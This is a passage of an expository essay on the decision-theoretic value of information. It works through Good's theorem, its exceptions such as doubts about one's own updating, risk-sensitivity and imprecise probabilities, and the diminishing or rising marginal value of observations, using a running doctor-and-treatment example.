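Good's proof requires that the agent update correctly and be certain in advance that it will. Skyrms gives the example of a prisoner who has no reason to want an observation because he believes his captor is about to put a worm in his brain that will make him update on the opposite of whatever he observes.

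Ordinary doubts about one's own future judgment are enough to cause the problem. Suppose A's rate is 0.7, so that one success with B should not make the doctor switch. She thinks that if the trial succeeds, there is a probability ε that she will be impressed enough to give B anyway. The trial succeeds half the time, and each mistaken switch lowers expected utility by 1/30, so the free trial is worth −ε/60.

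That trial was of no use to her in the first place. Neth, in *Rational Aversion to Information*, gives an example where the information is useful and an agent should still sometimes refuse it. Ann can bet on the second toss of a coin with an unknown bias. She can decline, risk $1 to win $1, or risk $10 to win $2. If she sees the first toss, she should think that the second has a two in three chance of landing the same way. The small bet on that side then has an expected gain of a third of a dollar. But if she overreacts and becomes, say, 95% sure, she will make the large bet, which by her present probabilities loses $2 on average. (Neth has her become 90% sure, but at exactly 90% the two bets look equally good to her.) If ε is the probability that she overreacts, seeing the first toss is worth:

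(1/3)(1 − ε) − 2ε

This is negative if ε is more than 1/7.

Neth proves that for every agent that gives some probability to not following Bayes' rule, there is a decision in which free information has negative value, as long as the agent's errors do not themselves indicate which action is better. Under the same condition, such doubts can never make information more valuable than Good's formula implies. The result also affects models that assume free information never has negative value, including one of AI systems that defer to humans.

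Neth argues that a rational agent need not be certain it will stay rational, because how it will update is a question of fact, about which it can have evidence. A stroke or a drug could interfere with a person's reasoning, people often misjudge evidence in well-documented ways, and AI systems can malfunction. This seems right, but it doesn't make ignorance a good general policy. Ann should still look if she thinks the chance of overreacting is below one in seven. An agent can protect itself by fixing its rule in advance. If the doctor writes down before the trial which results would justify giving B, and can hold herself to that rule, she regains the option of ignoring a result, which the proof relies on. Where that isn't possible, it can make sense to block the information. Neth's examples include blind grading, which stops a teacher from giving too much weight to a student's earlier marks.

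### Learning without Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule needs a definite result to update on, and experience doesn't always provide one. A doctor who hears a faint heart murmur may go from 30% to 60% sure of a defect without being able to state exactly what she heard. Skyrms shows that Good's theorem can do without such a statement. It is enough that, for every proposition q that matters to the decision and every set of probabilities P* that the agent might come to hold:

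P(q | my later probabilities will be P*) = P*(q)

If the doctor learned now that listening would leave her 60% sure of a defect, she would already be 60% sure. So when she supposes that she will have certain beliefs later, the treatment that would look best to her then also looks best to her now. The proof then works as before, with the possible later beliefs in place of the results.

Ulysses fails this condition before he sails past the Sirens. He expects their song to convince him that the rocks are safe, but that expectation doesn't convince him now. He therefore has good reason to avoid the song, or to have his crew stop him from acting on it. Similarly, according to Neth, Good himself noted in 1974 that the argument fails when you are deciding whether *someone else* should learn more before they choose.

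#### Evidence that the agent does not fully recognise

Good's proof also assumes that the possible results exclude one another and that the agent knows which one it has received. This can fail if the agent doesn't notice what it hasn't seen. Weatherson's *Deference and Infinite Frames* (2026) gives a small example with three equally likely states, a bet, and two sources of evidence. Declining the bet pays 0.

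| True state | Bet pays | States that the sharper source leaves open | States that the blunter source leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 and 3 | 1, 2 and 3 |
| 2 | 9 | 2 | 2 and 3 |
| 3 | −6 | 3 | 3 |

The sharper source always rules out at least as much as the blunter one. With no evidence, the agent bets and expects a payoff of 2. With the blunter source, it bets in states 1 and 2 and expects 4. With the sharper source, it bets only in state 2 and expects 3. In state 1, the sharper source leaves the agent unable to tell whether the bet would gain 3 or lose 6, so it declines and misses the gain. It could have inferred that the state was 1, because in state 3 the source would have ruled out state 1. But the agent updates only on what the source has ruled out, and doesn't consider what the source would have ruled out in other states.

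Having both sources is still better than having neither. A theorem that the economist John Geanakoplos published in 1989 explains why. Suppose evidence never rules out the true state, never leaves open a state in which the agent would have had evidence for something it has already ruled out, and any two sets of states it could leave open are either nested or don't overlap. Then the agent can't expect to do worse than with no evidence, but it can do worse than it would have done with less evidence, as it does here.

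In 2021 Kevin Dorst and colleagues replaced conditions on the evidence with a condition on trust. An agent *totally trusts* its later self if, for any quantity and any threshold t, learning that the later self's expectation of the quantity is at least t makes the agent's own expectation at least t. They proved that, when there are finitely many states, an agent totally trusts its later self if and only if it never expects a fixed action to do better than the one its later self would choose.

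Weatherson shows that the equivalence can fail when there are infinitely many states. Someone tosses a coin until it lands tails, and the later self learns only that there were at least n tosses, where n is the true number. For every i, a bet pays 2ⁱ if there were more than i tosses, and nothing otherwise. Each bet has a positive expected payoff at the start. But by its own probabilities, the later self has no better option than bet n, which always pays nothing. The example needs payoffs with no upper limit, which lead to paradoxes elsewhere in decision theory, so it is less worrying than the case with three states.

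### Preferences that are sensitive to risk

The philosopher Lara Buchak defends a theory in which a rational agent can give the worst outcomes more weight than expected utility does. In one version, the agent starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by the square of the probability of doing at least that well.

Suppose such an agent can take 60 for certain or a gamble that pays 100 with probability 0.5 and nothing otherwise. The agent values the gamble at 25, so it takes the 60. A free signal would move the chance of winning to 0.8 or 0.2, with equal probability. At 0.8 the agent would value the gamble at 64 and take it, while at 0.2 it would still take the 60.

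Before seeing the signal, though, the agent faces a 40% chance of ending up with 100, a 50% chance of 60 and a 10% chance of nothing. It values this prospect at 60 × 0.9² + 40 × 0.4² = 55, which is less than 60, so it refuses the signal. An agent that maximised the plain average would expect 70 and accept it. Good's proof fails here because it requires the values of the choices after each result to average to the value of the plan, and they don't when the probabilities are squared. The cautious agent would be willing to see the signal if it could ignore it, but it knows that it will act on it.

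Critics treat this as an objection to the theory. As Neth recounts, Peter Wakker showed in 1988 that agents who violate expected utility's independence axiom will sometimes reject free information. Under this axiom, a part that two gambles share should not affect the choice between them. Wakker concluded that violating the axiom is irrational, and Buchak also considers the rejection of free information a serious drawback. Neth thinks the objection has lost much of its force, since expected utility maximisers should also refuse information when they doubt their own updating. But Ann refuses because she fears a mistake, whereas the risk-sensitive agent refuses even though it is certain that it will update correctly and choose what it then prefers. That is harder to defend, unless one accepts that a plan can be reasonable as a whole even when the agent would not want to carry out some of its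 parts.

### Imprecise probabilities

Some philosophers hold that an agent with very little evidence should have a set of probabilities rather than a single one. On their view, an action is permissible unless some alternative is better according to every probability in the set. *Trust the Evidence* (Molinari 2023) discusses a puzzle about such agents that Roger White first raised.

Jack has a fair coin, and he knows whether a certain claim is true. You know nothing about the claim, so your probabilities for it range from just above 0 to just below 1. Jack paints over both sides of the coin, then writes the claim on one side and its denial on the other, with the true one on the heads side. He offers you a bet that wins $100 on heads and loses $90 on tails. Before the toss, the probability of heads is one half, so the bet is worth $5 on average.

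Suppose you see how the coin lands before you bet. If the claim is facing up, the coin landed heads if and only if the claim is true, and you have no idea whether it is. If the denial is facing up, you are in the same position. Either way, your probability of heads now covers almost everything between 0 and 1, and you may turn down the bet. An agent that foresees this is permitted to pay a small amount to bet without looking.

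Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele replied that it is also always permissible to look, on one way of extending the decision rule to a series of choices. Molinari defends such agents differently, arguing that they still defer to their informed selves. An agent here accepts a gamble if it has a positive expected value under every probability in the agent's set. Molinari's principle, *Strong Total Trust*, requires the agent to accept a gamble on the supposition that its informed self would accept it.

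Agents that update every probability in their set by Bayes' rule always meet this requirement. After each result that would lead the informed self to accept the gamble, the gamble's expected value is positive under every updated probability. Its average across those results is therefore also positive, so the agent accepts the gamble on the supposition that one of them occurs.

The proof is sound, but it helps little with Jack's coin. After the toss, the informed self would accept neither the bet nor the opposite bet, so deferring to it requires nothing in either case. Molinari acknowledges that valuing evidence in this sense is weaker than never paying to avoid it. An agent with imprecise probabilities will respect any definite judgement the evidence would lead it to, but the problem arises when evidence leaves it with fewer definite judgements than before.

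### Refining values instead of beliefs

So far the agent has been unsure only about the world, not about its values. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, prove a similar theorem for an agent that can think further about its values before it chooses. They model this as *refinement*, in which the agent divides an option into more specific versions, decides how much it values each, and can then choose between them. In their example, an arborist and a baker both want a rare orange. They first see sharing it as a single option, but then notice that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind, so one way of sharing is much better for both.

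The theorem has two main assumptions. By the *refinement reflection principle*, the agent's present utility for an option equals the utility that it expects to give the option after refining it. *Refinement uncertainty* means that the agent doesn't know in advance how it will value the versions. Suppose it refines its best option, A, into versions that it will value at u₁ and u₂. Let q be the probability it will then give to getting the first version if it simply chose A. Then, writing E for an expectation:

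E[max(u₁, u₂)] > E[q · u₁ + (1 − q) · u₂] = U(A)

The higher of two different numbers is always above their weighted average, and by the reflection principle the agent expects that average to equal the present utility of A. Refining A therefore has a strictly positive expected value, whereas under Good's theorem a free signal can be worth zero.

The difference depends on whether the agent can choose between versions of an option. Suppose A has a utility of 10, and the agent expects to discover that A has two equally likely versions, worth 12 and 8. If the agent can pick the better version, it gains 2. If it can't control which version it gets, A is still worth 10 and the agent gains nothing from the discovery, unless some other option is now better. London and Mohseni assume that the agent can choose each version separately, so their theorem covers discovering new options as well as clarifying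 values.

The reflection principle also allows gains that aren't real, because it constrains only the *average* of the later valuations. Suppose the agent now values both versions at 10, but a passing mood will make one seem worth 12 and the other 8, with an equal chance of favoring either. Each version's average later valuation is still 10, so the principle holds, and the inequality gives a gain of 2. But an agent that knows this about its moods should expect 10 whichever version it picks. Ruling out such cases requires a counterpart of Skyrms's condition, under which the agent must now value a version at 12 on the supposition that it will later value it at 12. Without that condition, the theorem would imply that an agent should reflect even if it expected a skilled manipulator to guide its reflection, as long as the manipulator was equally likely to push in either direction.

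The uncertainty assumption is less of a problem. The theorem needs only some chance that the two versions differ in value. London and Mohseni's definition ensures this by giving positive probability to every range of valuations, however high or low, which is much more than the proof requires. They also argue that the two versions will almost surely differ in value because each valuation varies continuously, but that doesn't follow, since the two valuations could vary together and always match.

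London and Mohseni also assume that the decision to reflect is not itself evidence about anything, which avoids problems like the look inside Newcomb's box. The basic theorem assumes that reflection is free. They also show that if each refinement has a fixed cost and the gains keep shrinking towards zero, the agent should continue until the next gain is smaller than the cost.

In games, ordinary information can be harmful. They consider a game in which whatever one player wins the other loses, and let one player divide an action into two versions with slightly different payoffs. If these differences are independent for the two players, the game almost certainly stops being one of pure conflict. They prove that both players can then expect to gain, provided the players reach the equilibrium with the greatest total welfare.

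Independence makes this possible, and it fits the orange better than it fits many other conflicts. London and Mohseni point out that whatever one player gains from a new move in chess or poker, the other still loses. Two people dividing a sum of money, who each care only about getting as much as they can, would gain nothing from describing the division in more detail.

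## Why further information usually loses value, and when it does not

Under the assumptions of Good's proof, another free trial of treatment B never lowers the doctor's expected success rate, however many trials she has already seen. But all the trials together cannot be worth more to her than knowing B's true success rate.

Write V(n) for the expected utility of choosing after n observations. Then:

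V(0) ≤ V(1) ≤ V(2) ≤ … ≤ V(0) + EVPI

The *marginal value* of the nth observation is V(n) − V(n − 1), the value it adds to the observations before it. The marginal values of the first n observations add up to V(n) − V(0), so their sum can't exceed the EVPI, the value of learning the true state. In the treatment example the EVPI is 0.08, so at most eight trials can have a marginal value of 0.01 or more, however many the doctor runs. In general, for any c > 0, at most EVPI/c observations can have a marginal value of c or more.

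This limit requires few assumptions, and the observations don't have to be independent or even of the same kind. It implies that the valuable observations must run out, but not when they will come. An agent could make a hundred worthless observations before the first useful one.

The limit also depends on the decision and the state staying fixed. If a thousand later patients will get the treatment the doctor chooses, the EVPI is 80, and many more trials can be worth running. If B's success rate drifts as the disease evolves, old results go out of date, so the doctor always has more to learn.

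The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) sets no limit on the value of further observations if it is infinite. *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information* (Chade and Schlee, 2001) describes an agent that picks a number a, zero or higher, and gets a utility of 2a − s·a². The state s is either 0 or 1. If s is 1, the best choice is 1, but if s is 0, a larger number is always better. Each observation is s plus random noise from a normal distribution with variance 1. When the two states are equally likely, the agent's expected utility after n observations is 1.5 + 0.5eⁿ. The first observation is worth about 0.9, the second 2.3 and the third 6.3, and the values keep growing. If the lower state were a small positive number instead of 0, the EVPI would be finite. The marginal values would then have to fall eventually, although they might rise for a long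 time first.

### What is left to learn

After a signal, the agent can calculate a new EVPI from its posterior. Before the signal arrives, it can calculate the average of these new values over the possible results:

expected remaining EVPI = EVPI − EVSI

The EVPI is the difference between the value the agent could expect if it knew the state and the value it can expect now. A signal doesn't change the first value on average, because the agent's probabilities after the signal average out to its prior. On average it raises the second by the EVSI, the expected value of that signal, so the EVPI falls by the same amount. The value the agent gets from an observation is therefore no longer available from later ones.

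For the doctor, the figures are as follows:

| Trials of B | Value of all the trials | Added by the last trial | Expected remaining EVPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.047 |
| 2 | 0.050 | 0.017 | 0.030 |
| 3 | 0.050 | 0 | 0.030 |
| 4 | 0.060 | 0.010 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.062 | 0.002 | 0.018 |

The decline is uneven. The third trial adds nothing because no result would give the doctor a reason to change her mind. If the first two trials succeeded, B's expected rate is 3/4, and a failure would only bring it down to 3/5, level with A. If one of the two succeeded, another success would only bring B up to 3/5. The fourth trial is useful only when two of the first three succeeded, which leaves B exactly level with A. The trial is worth 0.04 in that case, which occurs a quarter of the time, so its average value is 0.01.

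So even in a simple problem, an agent that stopped as soon as an observation had no value would stop too early, because it has to run the third trial, which adds nothing by itself, to get to the fourth.

#### The average and the single case

The doctor calculates these averages before any trial. Once she has seen some results, the value of what is left to learn may be higher or lower than she expected. If the first trial succeeds, the remaining EVPI is 0.072, only a little below the original 0.08. She now prefers B, but B could still easily be worse than A. If the first trial fails, the remaining EVPI is 0.021. The average of the two is 0.047, as the table shows.

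The value of the second trial also depends on the first result. After a success, the second trial is worth 0.033, the same as the first, because a failure would make the doctor switch back to A. After a failure, it is worth nothing, because a success would raise B's expected rate only to 1/2, too low for the doctor to choose B.

The remaining EVPI can also rise. Suppose the first trial failed, leaving an EVPI of 0.021. If the second trial succeeds, the remaining EVPI rises to 0.051, because B is a serious candidate again and the doctor still knows little about it. If the second trial fails too, the remaining EVPI falls to 0.006. The second trial has a 1/3 probability of success, so the average remaining EVPI is still 0.021, as it must be because the second trial was worth nothing.

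A surprise can have a much larger effect. Suppose the doctor had started out 99% sure that B never works, and otherwise thought every success rate equally likely. The EVPI would then be only 0.0008. A single success would rule out the possibility that B never works and raise the EVPI to 0.072, ninety times its previous value. The doctor would expect such a success only once in 200 trials with new patients, so it hardly affects the average. But an agent that has just seen one should not treat the subject as settled just because further information usually loses value.

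### How fast the value falls

The limit on the sum doesn't determine how quickly the marginal values shrink. Moscarini and Smith (2002), in *The Law of Large Demand for Information*, worked out the rate for an agent that can buy many independent observations of the same kind. The agent decides in advance how many to buy, sees them all, and then chooses an action. They assume finitely many states and actions, a single best action in each state, and observations that never completely rule out a state.

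Suppose a doctor has to say which of two equally likely conditions a patient has, and gets a utility of 1 if she is right and 0 if she is wrong. A blood measurement averages 0 under one condition and 1 under the other, with a standard deviation of 1 in both. She will be wrong 31% of the time with one measurement, 16% with four, 2.3% with sixteen and 0.13% with thirty-six. The first measurement raises her expected utility by 0.19, the second by 0.07 and the third by 0.05.

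This pattern comes from the way evidence adds up. Each measurement has a *log-likelihood ratio*, the logarithm of how much more probable the measurement is under one condition than under the other. The doctor's choice depends only on whether the sum of these logarithms is above or below a threshold. In this example, each measurement moves the total towards the truth by 1/2 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. After thirty-six measurements, the total has an average of 18 and a standard deviation of 6, so the evidence favours the wrong condition only if the total is more than three standard deviations below its average.

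With more measurements, the average total grows in proportion to n, while the typical random variation grows only in proportion to √n. Errors therefore need larger and larger departures from what normally happens. The branch of probability called large deviation theory shows that the chance of such departures shrinks exponentially. In 1952 the statistician Herman Chernoff used the theory to compare statistical tests. Moscarini and Smith extended his reasoning to the value of information, and found that for large n:

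expected remaining EVPI ≈ c · ρⁿ / √n

marginal value of another observation ≈ c · (1 − ρ) · ρⁿ / √n

The constant c depends on the agent's prior and utilities and on the signal. The number ρ is between 0 and 1 and depends only on the signal. If f(x | L) and f(x | H) are the probability densities of a result x in the two states, then:

ρ = minₜ ∫ f(x | L)ᵗ · f(x | H)¹⁻ᵗ dx

where t runs from 0 to 1. If the two densities are almost the same, ρ is close to 1 and the observations are nearly useless. If they barely overlap, ρ is close to 0. For the blood measurement, ρ is 0.88, so each extra measurement is eventually worth a little less than 88% of the one before.

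When there are more than two states, the pair that is hardest to tell apart determines ρ. After enough observations, the agent has practically ruled out confusing any other pair, so the value of another observation comes almost entirely from separating those two states, whatever the agent's prior beliefs and goals.

#### How much cheap information to buy

Because the marginal value of information falls exponentially, demand for it grows only slowly as its price falls. An agent that pays a price k for each observation should keep observing until the next one would be worth less than k. For very low prices, Moscarini and Smith show that the best number of observations is roughly log k / log ρ, and a more exact formula comes within one observation of it. For the blood measurement, each tenfold cut in the price or tenfold increase in the stakes adds about eighteen measurements.

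A better signal has a higher total value, but at low prices the agent buys less of it. Better observations leave less uncertainty for later ones to reduce, so the marginal value of another observation is eventually lower than it would be with a worse signal. Suppose a more precise instrument halves the standard deviation of each reading. One new reading is then as informative as four old ones, and a tenfold cut in the price leads the agent to buy fewer than five more.

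The number ρ also ranks almost any two signals. Any agent that buys enough observations will prefer the signal with the lower ρ. How many are enough depends on the agent's prior and utilities, and there may be no sample size that is enough for every agent. *Comment on "The Law of Large Demand for Information"* (Azrieli, 2014) shows that requiring such a size is a stricter test than comparing ρ.

#### Where the decline is slower

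The treatment example doesn't fit these assumptions, because B's success rate could be any number between 0 and 1. However many trials the doctor runs, some possible rates are too close to 0.6 to tell apart from it. When the number of trials n is 3, 8, 13 or any later number in that series, the expected remaining EVPI is exactly 0.12/(n + 1). It is 0.030 after three trials, 0.013 after eight and 0.0012 after ninety-eight. To halve the remaining EVPI, the doctor has to roughly double the number of trials. With the blood measurement, she would only have to add about five each time.

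The marginal value of a trial is then roughly 0.12/n² on average, which declines quickly but not exponentially. The cases that stay unresolved matter less and less, because a doctor who can't tell whether B's rate is 0.59 or 0.61 loses little by choosing wrongly.

Moscarini and Smith's exact formula also doesn't apply to trials that can only succeed or fail. It requires that the log-likelihood ratio not be confined to evenly spaced values, and with only two possible results the ratio is always confined in this way. Even if B's rate could take only two values, so that the chance of error did fall exponentially, some trials could add nothing, like the third trial in the table.

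In any fixed decision problem, the gain from one more observation soon becomes tiny, but for any number of observations there is some other problem, with its threshold in just the right place, where the next one still matters. Moscarini and Smith contrast the exponential result with earlier work by Enno Mammen, who looked for the decision problem in which moving from n observations to n + 1 helps most. That greatest gain falls only in proportion to 1/n.

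### When later observations are worth more

If A's known rate is 0.7, the first trial of B is worth nothing by itself but the second adds 0.017, so the two are complements. The added value then falls to 0.008 for the third trial and 0.002 for the fourth.

The better A is, the more trials of B are needed before they have any value. If A's known success rate is 0.9, eight successes in eight trials would only bring B level with A, so eight trials or fewer are worth nothing. Perfect information about B would still be worth 0.005. For any number of trials the doctor plans, there is some known rate for A at which that many trials would be useless but a larger number would be useful.

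*Optimal Learning for Sequential Decisions in Laboratory Experimentation* (2020) describes the same pattern in expensive laboratory experiments. The value of repeating an experiment may follow an S-shaped curve, nearly flat at first, then steep, then flat again, so the value of a single experiment is a poor guide to whether to start. The paper recommends choosing the number of repetitions with the highest average value per experiment. With A's rate at 0.7, that is two or three trials, which are both worth 0.0083 per trial. The paper also proposes testing for an S-curve by checking whether two repetitions are worth more than one. Read literally, this test is too weak, since they usually are. The curve bends upwards at the start if two repetitions are worth more than *twice* as much as one.

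A doctor who can look at each result before continuing doesn't have to commit to both trials. With A at 0.7, she can plan on two but stop if the first fails. This keeps the full expected gain of 0.017 and takes one and a half trials on average. But she has to consider the two trials together from the start, because she will never begin if she considers only whether the next trial is worth running.

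Free information can also make paid information more attractive. *Free Information Acquisition* (2023) argues that the promise of free information later can lead an agent to acquire more than it otherwise would. With A at 0.7, the doctor shouldn't pay anything for a single trial. But if she knows a second trial will be free, she should pay up to 0.017 for the first, because the two results together can justify switching to B.

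#### Weak signals

In the cases above, whole trials were worth nothing. In 1984 the economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz found a similar effect when a signal becomes gradually more accurate. They gave conditions under which the marginal value of information is zero when an agent has no information. If the information is ever worth anything, its marginal value must therefore rise somewhere.

Suppose a forecaster must state a probability of rain, a, and receives a penalty of (a − s)², where s is 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. Rain has a prior probability of one half. Before answering, the forecaster sees a report that is right with probability (1 + θ)/2, so the report is a guess at θ = 0 and certain at θ = 1. The best answer is (1 + θ)/2 if the report predicts rain and (1 − θ)/2 if it doesn't. This makes the expected penalty (1 − θ²)/4 and the value of the report θ²/4. A report that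 is right 55% of the time has a value of 0.0025, which is 1% of the value of certainty. A report that is right 60% of the time is four times as valuable.

The general argument has two parts. Let a₀ be the best action with no information, and let q(y | s, θ) be the probability of the result y in state s. Slightly better information lets the agent adjust its action after each result. But a₀ was already the best choice, and near the best choice a small adjustment gains almost nothing. The other possible gain comes from the change in the probabilities of the results:

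Σₛ P(s) · U(a₀, s) · Σᵧ q′(y | s, 0)

Here q′ is the rate at which the probability of a result changes as θ increases from zero. An agent that would do the same thing after every result gets the same payoff in a given state whichever result it sees. In each state the probabilities of all the results add up to 1, so their changes add up to zero, and the whole expression is zero.

The effect is often stronger when there are only a few actions to choose from. *Free Information Acquisition* explains that a weak signal hardly changes the agent's beliefs, so unless the agent was exactly indifferent beforehand, the signal leaves its choice unchanged and is worth nothing. For example, when A is at 0.6, the report from the clerk who copied the doctor's trial result is worthless until the clerk's error rate falls below 20%. Its value then rises steadily to 0.033 as the error rate falls further.

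#### When weak signals do have value

Radner and Stiglitz assumed finitely many states and results. Chade and Schlee extended the theorem to more general problems and separated its conditions into those on the decision and those on the signal. The best action must be unique and change gradually as beliefs change. The signal's probabilities must change smoothly as information increases from zero, and a little information must move beliefs only a little.

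Each group excludes a familiar case. If A's rate were exactly 0.5, the doctor would start out indifferent between A and B. The clerk's report would then be worth something even with an error rate of 49%, because the slightest evidence would break the tie. Or suppose the doctor has a 1% chance of learning B's exact rate and a 99% chance of learning nothing. This is little information on average, but it can change her beliefs a lot when it arrives. The 1% chance is worth 1% of the EVPI and a 2% chance is worth twice as much, so there is no range of small chances over which the information is worthless.

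*A tight sufficient condition for Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information* (De Lara and Gilotte, 2007) gives a condition that concerns only the signal. It depends, roughly, on how fast the signal starts to move the agent's beliefs as the amount of information increases from zero. If that initial speed is zero, the marginal value of information starts at zero whatever the agent's utilities; otherwise, it starts above zero for some utilities. The forecaster example shows why both approaches are useful. The report moves the forecaster's probability by θ/2, so beliefs start moving at once and De Lara and Gilotte's condition doesn't apply. The marginal value starts at zero only because the forecaster adjusts smoothly from a unique best answer. Someone who had to make an all-or-nothing bet on rain at even odds would gain from even the weakest report.

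Whether the theorem applies can depend on details that are easy to overlook. Suppose a firm tries to learn how strongly its sales respond to price by moving its price away from one at which sales are pure noise. In Chade and Schlee's version, doubling the price change doubles the effect on sales while the noise stays the same. This is as informative as having four times as many observations, so a small price change teaches the firm very little. By contrast, a shopper who learns about a product by trying more samples gets the same kind of evidence from each one, and in several standard models even the first sample has a positive marginal value. Chade and Schlee admit that there is little basis for choosing between such models.

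They consider the theorem's conditions strong. They also doubt that anyone will find a general theorem that rules out rising marginal value, because marginal value can rise for other reasons. If additional information makes more extreme beliefs possible, some decision will change only under those beliefs, as with the doctor and a treatment that works nine times in ten.

#### All or nothing

When the marginal value of information rises, it can be best to buy either all of it or none. Suppose accuracy θ costs the forecaster kθ. The net value is θ²/4 − kθ, which is highest at either θ = 0 or θ = 1, so the forecaster should buy complete accuracy if k is below 1/4 and none if k is above it. A tiny change in price around 1/4 can therefore switch the best choice from complete accuracy to none.

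Changing the units doesn't get rid of the problem. If we measure accuracy by t = θ², the value is t/4, which rises in a straight line, but the cost becomes k√t, which rises most steeply at the start. The forecaster's best choice is still all or nothing. Chade and Schlee prove more generally that if a small amount of information has no marginal value but does have a marginal cost, relabelling the amounts won't make the agent's problem well behaved.

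The same issue arises when an agent has to divide its observations among several options. Frazier and Powell (2010), in *Paradoxes in learning and the marginal value of information*, study an agent that wants to find the best option with a limited number of measurements. They find that when there are many identical options, it is often better to ignore some completely than to measure all of them equally.

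Suppose A's rate is 0.7 and there are ten untested treatments like B, each with its own unknown rate. The doctor has ten trials and must decide beforehand how to use them.

| How she divides the ten trials | Value |
|---|---|
| One trial of each of the ten treatments | 0 |
| Two trials of each of five treatments | 0.043 |
| Four trials of one treatment and three of each of two others | 0.062 |
| Five trials of each of two treatments | 0.052 |
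| All ten trials of one treatment | 0.036 |

Spreading the tests evenly is useless, because one success isn't enough to recommend any treatment. Testing only one treatment is better, but the doctor then learns more than she needs to about it and gives up the chance to find that another is excellent. The best plan in the table tests only three of the ten treatments, although the doctor has no reason to think the other seven are worse.

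Frazier and Powell also show that the value of information is "eventually concave", meaning that once every option has been measured enough times, each further measurement is worth less than the last. The case for neglecting some options is therefore strongest when measurements are scarce.

In *On the magnification of small biases in decision-making*, Davies, Van Wesep and Waters (2019) analyse a related model and find that a person choosing among identical options should usually study one closely, another less closely, and each further option less still. The choice of which to study most is arbitrary, so even the slightest bias is enough to decide it, and the person will then divide the effort to give the favoured option the best chance of being chosen. Someone who sees only the final choices could easily mistake a small bias for a large one.

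#### Does it depend on how one measures information?

Radner and Stiglitz acknowledged that the marginal value of information depends on how one measures its quantity. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, proposes a measure under which marginal value never rises. Under this measure, the quantity of information in a signal is the average distance between the agent's posterior and its prior, for a suitable notion of distance. One example is the reduction in *entropy*, a standard measure of uncertainty in bits or nats. For each quantity, the agent may choose the signal of that size that is best for its decision.

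The proof relies on mixing signals. Suppose an agent knows the best signal of size 2 and the best signal of size 4. If it tosses a coin to decide which to observe, it gets an average size of 3 and an average value halfway between the two. The best signal of size 3 is at least as good as that, so the graph of value against size can't fall below a straight line between any two of its points. The graph also rises from the start, because a small chance of complete information is always available and has a positive value.

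When A's success rate is 0.7, one trial of B gives 0.193 nats of information about B's rate but has no value. A second trial adds only 0.137 nats, yet the two trials together have positive value. If the doctor tosses a coin to decide whether to run two trials or none, she gets 0.165 nats on average, which is less than one trial gives, but the expected value is 0.008. On Whitmeyer's account, one trial is therefore an inefficient way to use that amount of information.

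Whitmeyer also considers the opposite case, in which the agent gets the *least* useful signal of each size. If there are finitely many states and actions, small quantities of information then have zero value at almost every prior, because some signals never move the agent's beliefs far enough to change its choice.

This reply explains where the rising marginal value comes from, but the practical problem remains. The doctor can't buy an arbitrary signal of 0.1 nats. She can only buy trials, each at its own price, and the first is still worth nothing by itself. A coin toss wouldn't help her either, because she should run both trials if together they are worth their cost, and neither if they aren't. Whitmeyer's measure fits an agent that can design its own signals and whose costs depend on how far those signals move its beliefs. The number of pieces is a more useful measure for an agent that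 has to take evidence in fixed pieces.

### Resilience

Two options can have the same expected value even though an agent would gain much more by studying one than the other. The philosopher Amanda Askell explains this with the idea of *resilience* in her 2017 talk *The Moral Value of Information*. A credence, or degree of belief, is resilient if the agent expects new evidence to change it little.

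One coin has landed heads about half the time in a million tosses. Nobody has ever tossed a second coin, which could have any bias. The probability of heads on the next toss is one half for both. With the uniform prior from the treatment example, one head would raise that probability to 2/3 for the untested coin, but would raise it by only about one two-millionth for the tested coin.

The doctor's belief about B becomes more resilient with each trial. If B's expected rate after n trials is m, a success raises it by (1 − m)/(n + 3) and a failure lowers it by m/(n + 3), so no later result can change it much when n is large. The total movement still to come is also limited. The variance of B's rate under the uniform prior is 1/12, and the first n trials remove, on average, a fraction n/(n + 2) of it. The first trial removes a third, and the first ten remove five-sixths. Further trials usually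 lose value mainly because they have less and less power to change what the doctor believes, and so what she does.

A belief can also be resilient without a long series of tosses. Askell notes that someone who sees an untested coin taken from a pile of fair ones has evidence that it is fair too. And someone who lives in a world with few very biased coins may need much less evidence, because their prior already gives little weight to a strong bias.

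Askell uses resilience to argue that, when two projects have the same expected value, it is often better to choose the one with less evidence behind it. Many people conclude the opposite because of a common complaint about expected value. GiveWell, an organisation that evaluates charities, worried in 2016 that explicit calculations of expected value do not penalise ignorance. A wild guess that some research would save two lives seems to count for more than a life that one can certainly save. Whether to prefer the project with more evidence is close to the question that perplexed Keynes.

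In one of the talk's examples, doctors can treat patients with a well-tested drug that adds five years of life on average, or a new one that is equally likely to add two years or ten. The new drug's average is six years, so it is the better choice without more information. A trial would show which figure is right. If it is two years, doctors will switch to the old drug and each patient will gain three years, but if it is ten, they will keep using the new drug and the trial will change nothing. The trial is therefore worth an average of 1.5 years per patient. Another trial of the old drug would be worth practically nothing, because its effect is already well established.

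The trial costs $5,000 and each course of treatment costs $100. Spending the $5,000 on the new drug instead would treat fifty people and add about 300 years of life. On these figures, the trial is the better use of the money if more than 200 later patients will benefit. (Askell's text gives 2,000.) With fewer patients, it is better to spend the money on treatment, and the weak evidence is no reason to run the trial.

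The six-year average already takes into account Askell's sceptical prior, under which most new drugs do little or nothing. This matters because the argument compares the new drug with a well-tested alternative of equal expected value. If the average were an uncorrected, exaggerated reading of one impressive result, the two expected values would not be equal.

But low resilience alone does not make information valuable, because the value also depends on how far the agent's beliefs would have to move to change its decision. With A's rate at 0.7, the doctor's belief about B is just as easy to change as before, yet one trial is worth nothing. If A's rate were 0.1, she would already prefer B, and even perfect information would be worth only 0.005.

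Askell suggests that large donors should probably spread their money over more projects if the value of information falls steeply enough. This is a good way to learn when the first small grant to a project teaches a donor the most. But Frazier and Powell's result favors giving larger grants to fewer projects when a small grant can't produce convincing evidence. Ten pilot studies that are each too small to change anyone's mind are worth less than three that are large enough, even if the donor knows equally little about all ten projects.

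## When exploring is worth its cost

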